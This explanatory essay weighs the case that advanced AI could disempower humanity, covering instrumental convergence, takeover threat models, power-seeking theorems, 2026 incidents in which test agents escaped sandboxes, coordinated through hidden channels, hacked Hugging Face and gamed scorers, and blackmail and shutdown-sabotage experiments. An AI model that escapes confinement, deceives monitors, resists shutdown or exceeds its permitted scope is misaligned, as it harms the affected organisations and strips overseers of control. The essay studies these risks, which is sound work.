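An agent could come into conflict with people even if its goal were harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If success is worth 1 and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, the expected value is 0.98 if the robot leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch.

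This calculation includes no fear of death, and it would be the same if the robot's goal were to cure a disease. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in the years around 2010.

The claim is more convincing for some goals than for others. A coffee robot gains nothing from a second kitchen, and Drexler's translator has no use for extra resources once it has finished the text, but an agent told to make as much money as possible could always use more computers. The danger is therefore greatest when a goal has no stopping point and the agent has a long time to pursue it.

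A misaligned superintelligence would also have to be able to take the resources it wanted. Bengio and colleagues sketch how it might do so. It would first plan and acquire skills and money, then gain influence through persuasion, bribery and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered diseases. Until robots could do all the physical work, it would need people to run power stations and make chips, but it could pay or deceive them. Confining it to the internet might not help much, since even the head of a large organisation could now do the whole job remotely. It might also keep a bargain with people for as long as it needed them.

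Some people who warn that a superintelligent agent would defeat humans don't claim to know how it would win. They compare it to a chess program that is sure to beat its human opponents even though they can't predict its moves. But chess gives both players equal forces. A program that started with only its king and pawns would lose to a competent amateur, and humans would start this contest with control of nearly everything. The comparison shows that people can't list every possible attack in advance, but not that any of them would succeed.

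### Agency and intelligence

Bengio and colleagues think that agency, more than intelligence, makes an AI system dangerous. Agency depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how well it reasons, and what actions it can take. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but has almost no way to affect the world because they cannot move. A system that predicted the weather better than any human but pursued no goals would have no reason to resist being switched off. But a general agent with superhuman abilities could be very dangerous even if its drive to preserve itself were no stronger than an ordinary person's.

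They therefore propose building a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. They admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results, much as today's scaffolds do with language models.

Their case for the danger itself is modest. They describe ways people could lose control that nobody has shown to be impossible, and they say the likelihood is very hard to estimate. Very few claims about future technology have been proved impossible, so this is a low standard. Their conclusion relies on the principle that people should be cautious when the harm could be extreme.

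### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to specify when a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its developers reward it for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the new code still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but a much greater risk of a catastrophic blackout.

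Developers could fix this fault once they noticed it. The theorem is about whether they could write an objective without such faults from the start. It assumes the following.

- Developers fix the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings, and the objective scores only results, never the actions that produced them.
- The agent is so capable that it finds the plan with the highest expected score.
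- Learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other outcome. A second version of the theorem allows lessons to carry over within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.
- Whether an outcome is good has no bearing on whether the agent can bring it about.
- Any particular outcome is rarely within the agent's reach.

The authors also have in mind a world where pursuing an arbitrary objective would turn out far worse than doing nothing. Under these conditions, a safe objective must contain at least

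D/p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe,

D = v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s)),

where s is the share of outcomes that are safe and v is the probability of safety that the developers require.

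If 1% of outcomes are safe, the developers require a 50% chance of safety, and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large figure because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that developers would need to specify millions or billions of them. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how little an agent can learn about one outcome from another. People, for example, don't need a separate lesson for every possible blackout. Marklund and colleagues argue that learning from similar cases probably wouldn't solve the problem, but leave a full treatment to later work.

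Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities can do better than one that does nothing. The danger comes from an agent pursuing a slightly wrong objective with great competence. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that developers keep correcting as the agent works. It also doesn't settle how most current models will behave, since they stop learning before release and aren't explicitly maximising anything when people use them.

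### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole sequence by dividing it into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build agents that plan, understand their situation, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking | 65% | 65% |
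| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
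| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first circulated the report in 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10%. The spread of AI agents since then bears mostly on the first two steps. Someone who now considers both certain and leaves the other probabilities unchanged gets a total of 9.9%, without becoming more pessimistic about alignment.

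The third and fifth steps are much more contentious. Raising both from 40% to 80% gives a total of about 21%, while lowering both to 10% gives 0.3%. The report's reviewers gave an even wider range of totals, from far below 1% to more than 75%.

Some critics think that calculations like this understate the danger. Any claim looks less probable if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a cautious number, a mistake that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People also forget how much more likely the later steps become if the earlier ones happen. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three steps has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying those chances gives 12.5%, but the chance that all three happen is 26%. Carlsmith's probabilities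 are meant to be conditional, but conditional probabilities are difficult to estimate by intuition. His chain also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI.

Other critics think such numbers exaggerate the danger. A detailed story makes each step feel more likely than it is, and there is no record of similar events to check the guesses against. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) notes that the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has put the probability of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on their dispute, reports that Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith's calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding who is right.

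### The drive to dominate

The most common objection to premise 4 is that intelligence does not imply ambition. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans compete for status and territory because evolution favoured ancestors who did. AI has no such history, so they see no reason to expect it to want to rule anyone. Pinker similarly thinks that doom scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report based on The Decoder's coverage. One of these scenarios is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In his earlier *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker called most such scenarios "preposterous".

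The objection is right about intelligence, but the coffee robot disables its switch without any drive to dominate, because doing so helps it deliver coffee. In an online exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun answered that engineers would add safeguards to the robot's objective. In the example above, any penalty greater than 0.02 for touching the switch would make the robot leave it alone. Russell worries that the robot might then find a tactic the penalty doesn't cover, such as locking people out of the kitchen. LeCun expects engineers to find and correct such faults, as they do with other machines. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether developers would have time to correct an agent's objective before a mistake became irreversible.

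Pinker also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase without limit. He says any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that words can be useful without being exact. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, even if it's unclear whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't become generally more capable than people, but it doesn't address the need for experiments, which would slow any takeover plan that depended on new biology or new machines.

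IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. According to Robbins, he also sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as protection against catastrophe. That dependence would make an early attempt to kill everyone self-defeating, but the protection would weaken as robots took over more of the work.

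### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Turner and colleagues. In a simple example of the idea, an agent is at a fork where the left path leads to shutdown and the right path leads to a room with three further exits. If someone assigns values to the four destinations at random, the best one is on the right three times out of four, so an agent that behaves optimally will avoid shutdown for most goals. Turner and colleagues proved a more general version for a wide class of decision problems.

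Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Premise 4 requires agents that would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is far more than preferring three exits to one. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and trained systems don't behave optimally. Turner himself has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained systems.

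The coffee example makes the same point as the theorem without any mathematics, so defenders of premise 4 can reply that they never needed the theorem. But the example doesn't show how strong the tendency would be in a real agent, or how easily training could suppress it. Experiments with actual models are much better evidence on these empirical questions than proofs about ideal ones.

### Early failures as a warning

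Another objection is that a successful takeover would have to be almost perfect. In *The Bullseye Framework* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that early general agents would be full of faults, like all complicated new software. Some of them might try to seize power, but they would do it badly and visibly. People would then have the evidence and the motive to make later systems safer.

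The chance that a takeover comes before the first visible failure depends on how likely each is relative to the other. Suppose that each misaligned agent has a 1% chance of taking over and a 50% chance of failing visibly, and otherwise does nothing that anyone notices. The chance that the takeover comes first is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%. If agents are better at hiding their misalignment and only 4% fail visibly, the chance rises to 20%.

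Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent too weak to win would do better to hide its intentions and appear cooperative until it was stronger. If developers removed every agent they caught deceiving them, the agents left might be the more skilful deceivers. But Bengio and colleagues also say that an agent about to be replaced might act at once, even with a poor chance of success, which would produce the sort of warning that titotal expects. A warning helps only if companies and governments respond to it, and a company racing its competitors may just fix the visible fault and carry on.

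### Intelligence and power

Highly intelligent people don't run the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh observes that physicists have less power than politicians, whose power comes from authority and the trust of people who cooperate with them. He also says companies are training AI to do valuable tasks such as programming, which aren't closely related to gaining power. If he is right, an agent could be far better than any human at science and still have no army, voters or legal right to own anything.

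This makes it less plausible that a lone machine would outwit everyone. But people can give authority to AI, and they have commercial reasons to do so. An agent that manages a company's purchasing already has some of the company's power. AI systems might also cooperate unusually well, because one model can run as many copies that communicate much faster than people do. Dwarkesh gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, which would be a very different route to losing control from the one in most takeover stories.

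### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defines one type, decisive risk, as a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In one ending of *AI 2027*, for example, an AI that appears to be aligned cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons once it finds humans in its way.

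An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms interact. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might weaken trust in elections while automated hacking damages infrastructure and job losses make politics less stable. None of these would be an existential catastrophe alone, but together they could leave society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

People could also lose control without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, those institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen even if each decision to replace a person with an AI system were sensible and legal, and no system secretly planned to take control.

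These slower dangers depend less on the disputed parts of the argument. An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, so it could happen even if premise 3 were false. Objections about a drive to dominate don't apply to it either. Carlsmith's 5% covers it only if AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. However, the prediction is harder to test, because almost any harmful trend could be described as a step towards collapse. Societies also adapt to slow changes, as they did to factories and mass media, so anyone who predicts an accumulative catastrophe has to explain why people wouldn't correct the harms as they appeared.

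## Agents acting outside their instructions: the evidence

Until recently, the evidence for premise 4 came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of several real organisations. Such incidents support the premise only if the agents' own behaviour helped to cause them, and reports often fail to distinguish three different things.

In a misconfiguration, a system does what its operators asked, but they set up its environment incorrectly. For example, an agent asked to attack a practice network might attack a real one because somebody left a connection open. Overreach means trying to complete the assigned task by going beyond what the operators allow. An independent aim is a goal that nobody assigned and that the system pursues even when it doesn't help with the task. An incident can involve more than one of these.

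Premise 4 doesn't require agents to have aims of their own. The coffee robot that disables its off switch is overreaching, even though its only goal is the one its owner gave it. A misconfiguration alone is evidence of careless operators, but more capable agents would have careless operators too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with other agents.

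Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Agents stuck on these tasks kept looking for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

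The agents got onto the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

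OpenAI then let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board, but over 90% of the 533 already active on it when the attack began quickly took part.

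#### The apparent motive

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and according to this text, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. These findings contradict much of the early coverage, which assumed that the agents wanted the answers. In July, for example, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and perhaps not even regarding this as cheating.

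METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for around 60 it was the main motive. For another 30 or so, the main motive was to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

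The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

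This was plainly overreach, and OpenAI's weak security made it possible. It is less clear whether any of the agents had an independent aim. Some ran experiments to help the others, although doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Trying to complete the assigned task can't explain this, so it is the closest thing to an independent aim in the incident. However, some of these agents had already concluded that their own chances were close to zero, and the experiments were still meant to help agents pass the test.

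OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool. In rare cases they improvised other channels, and the rewards strengthened the habit. Training also rewarded some cheating. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over the research model's training.

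Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, during ordinary training. On 27 June a security tool flagged the activity, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.

METR's investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail and warns that it may contain errors.

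### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during these runs. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company.

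Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it now thinks Mythos 5 was biased towards believing it was in a simulation because that belief allowed it to continue. When researchers replayed the run from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. The research model may have stopped only by chance, since it continued the attack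 in most of the replays.

Anthropic also conceded that it had been wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. METR's finding about motive relies on the same kind of text, so it calls for the same caution. In the Mythos 5 case, the written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which treated the environment as simulated and raised no alarm.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures, because the same company built all four tests. That explains how the models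 got online, but not why some continued after seeing signs that their targets were real.

The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, but how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity is a better measure than its rate across all runs. Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better with real systems.

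The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

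Faulty prompts in some runs implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overreached in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, AISI had not told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet. Most people would expect an employee to know, without being told, not to deceive strangers, and AISI had expected the same of models with alignment training. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions had real effects.

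Pinsent Masons also mentions that some commentators suspect the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. This is unlikely in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source.

Tests before release can also miss such behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. The company has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, but says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying ones before release.

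| Case | Misconfiguration | Overreach | Independent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | In part: weak isolation and impossible tasks | Yes, against explicit instructions | Possibly, in the sacrifices for other agents |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Yes: accidental internet access | Yes, on Anthropic's revised account | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes: accidental internet access | In part: it knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target | None found |
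| Anthropic's research model | Yes: accidental internet access | In part: it misread the evidence, then stopped | None found |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes: accidental internet access | Probably, though Anthropic has studied it less | None found |
| AISI's exercise | In some runs: faulty prompts | Yes, though AISI had left the limits unstated | None found |
| OpenAI's training runs in May | Yes: tasks that needed files the agents couldn't reach | Yes: attempts to get around limits on internet access | None reported |

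### Experiments on replacement and shutdown

An agent that tried to avoid replacement without being asked to would be much better evidence of an independent aim. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model managed e-mail for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in its instructions.

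In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The models behaved normally when they faced neither a threat to their goal nor replacement. Some used blackmail even when replacement was the only threat, which fits the definition of an independent aim.

The obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived, because Lynch and colleagues placed the threat and the secret close together and left the model few other ways to respond. A model that has learned from millions of stories may simply have written the scene the set-up suggested. The researchers acknowledged these weaknesses and had seen no such behaviour in real use.

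They also found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, but again only if we take the model's statements at face value.

A simpler experiment shows that ambiguous instructions can make a model appear to want to survive. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model also had orders to finish the problems. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some other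 models still interfered at times despite clear instructions, so ambiguity can't explain every case.

### Early failures or bad engineering

On one reading, the incidents are small versions of the failure that premise 4 predicts. Developers rewarded high scores, and the agents learned to pursue them in ways nobody intended. As instrumental convergence predicts, agents at OpenAI also acquired passwords, internet access and administrator rights, because these are useful for almost any task. On this reading, the damage was limited because the agents weren't very capable and people eventually noticed them. A more capable agent with the same tendencies would do more harm and be harder to stop.

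The incidents match only part of that prediction. Agents would also be expected to protect their own operation, but some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. They tried to fool the automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own cases. More worryingly, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after people challenged it in public.

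The other reading is that poor engineering was to blame. A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the agents at OpenAI used tactics they had learned because undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, with its standard safeguards switched off. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to find out what breaks.

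This reading has good experimental support. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, and the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. But the comparison with test flights doesn't fit everything that happened. One of the earliest warnings, in May, came from an ordinary training run in which an agent was supposed to complete a spreadsheet. The agent needed files from the internet, had no access, and tried to break through the block.

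The Breakthrough essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. People do use the word loosely, but the idea is coherent if it means pursuing aims that developers or users didn't intend. Under that definition, obeying a request for a bioweapon is misuse by the person who asked, not misalignment.

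#### Whether volition matters

Volition makes no difference to the victim, since Hugging Face would have had to clean up the same servers whether the agents had wanted to break in or had merely repeated a tactic that training had rewarded. The Breakthrough authors accept this, writing that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage." The coffee robot example doesn't depend on volition either. The "learned tactics" explanation doesn't really conflict with premise 4, because that premise is usually explained by training that rewards behaviour nobody intended.

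The two readings differ more in their predictions about whether developers can fix the problem. If the overreach came from a few bad habits, developers can remove it by fixing faulty tasks, rewarding agents for reporting failure honestly and securing their computers. But if capable agents tend to find whatever route to a goal remains open, each fix will leave other routes for the next model to find.

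The incidents so far do little to settle this, because we would expect them under either reading. Suppose someone considers the two readings equally likely, and gives such incidents a 90% chance under the first and a 60% chance under the second. By Bayes' theorem, the incidents then raise the probability of the first reading only from 50% to 60%. They should have a much larger effect on anyone who thought that well-known companies' models would never knowingly exceed their instructions.

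Better evidence would come from testing agents with a solvable task, explicit limits and the normal safeguards. If overreach disappeared under those conditions and did not return as models improved, the engineering reading would be right. The drop from 80% to 30% between Claude models is encouraging, and so are OpenAI's results with its commercial safeguards. But the rate would have to keep falling as people used more agents. Cutting it from one task in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would still leave 100 incidents in every ten million tasks.

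An agent would support the more worrying reading if it kept its access after its task was over, resisted a clear order to stop, or deceived its overseers when doing so couldn't improve its score. Nobody has reported a confirmed case outside an artificial experiment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic allows it to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express notes that the Anthropic investigation is separate from METR's November report on the company's research.

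## When fear of AI is warranted

Step 5 of the argument is that fear of advanced AI is warranted. Opponents often call this fear hysterical, and supporters call people who don't feel it complacent. The two sides may disagree about the danger, the evidence for it, or whether being afraid does any good.

### Fit, proportion and usefulness

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue in "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000) that every emotion presents its object in a certain way. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so it fits if the object is dangerous. Fear can fail to fit because it is the wrong emotion or because it is too strong or too weak. The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong or unwise to feel it. For example, a cruel joke may still be funny, and a danger may be real even if panic would make it worse.

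Suppose a swimmer sees a large fin close by. If it belongs to a basking shark, which eats plankton, his fear doesn't fit the danger. It is still in proportion to his evidence, because he can't tell one shark from another. The fear is useful if it sends him steadily to shore, but not if it makes him thrash about until he is exhausted. The next day he swims happily over a strong current hidden by calm water. Fear would now fit the danger and might save his life, but he has no evidence to justify it.

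Fear is warranted when it responds to a real danger and is in proportion to the evidence. Nobody can directly check whether superintelligence is a real danger, because none exists yet. So the dispute is mostly about proportion, which depends on how large the loss could be and how likely it is.

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 12 million a decade. An event that would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and that had a 0.15% chance of happening each decade, would cause about as many deaths on average. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 can reasonably worry more about traffic. This comparison leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, which many philosophers consider the greater loss.

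### Jonas and Sunstein on the worst case

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave the best-known defence of fear as a guide in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could threaten humanity's existence, people should give more weight to the forecast of doom than to the forecast of bliss. In his view, people may gamble with their own property but have no right to risk the existence of everyone, including people not yet born. He also thought that technology changes the world in large steps that are hard to reverse, whereas evolution makes small ones. He wanted people to make a deliberate effort to imagine distant harms, not to panic.

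His rule is hard to apply when both choices have a terrible worst case. AI might help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, so giving up AI also carries a risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precautionary rules in general for this reason, since they can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

In a 2002 article, Sunstein also described what he called "probability neglect": when a bad outcome is vivid, people respond to the outcome and hardly notice how likely it is. He cited an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18, much closer to what the probabilities justify. Extinction is at least as vivid as an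 electric shock, so a frightened person might feel much the same about a 0.01% chance of it as about a 10% chance.

Sunstein and Jonas conflict less than they appear to. Sunstein criticizes people who ignore probabilities they could know, while Jonas wrote about cases where nobody can calculate them. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein accepts extra precautions against catastrophes, particularly when their probability is unknown. How far Jonas's rule should apply to AI therefore depends on how much anyone knows about the probability of disaster.

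### What the surveys asked

The figures journalists quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round, which appeared in September 2026. The main question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

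Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, before most of the agents and incidents described in earlier sections. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then excluded people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents. Their median answer to the main question was 10% and their mean answer was 18.3%.

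The "10% median" in the press is therefore accurate, but it is easy to misread. The question has no deadline, and it covers a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but this exaggerates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question, and across all three versions 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%. If about 15 of them had said 5% instead, the combined median would have dropped below 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey, depending on the question.

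In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead had specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) debate their estimates for months. It asked only about extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Groups that already worry about AI give much higher estimates of existential risk. An audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before a talk on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes their high estimates partly to self-selection and partly to an added condition that AI development continues unimpeded.

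| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2016) | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | None | 5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, December 2024) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
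| AI specialists (Forecasting Research Institute, 2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk (February 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded | None | 40–60% |

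Estimates of risk are much higher when the threshold for disaster is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much.

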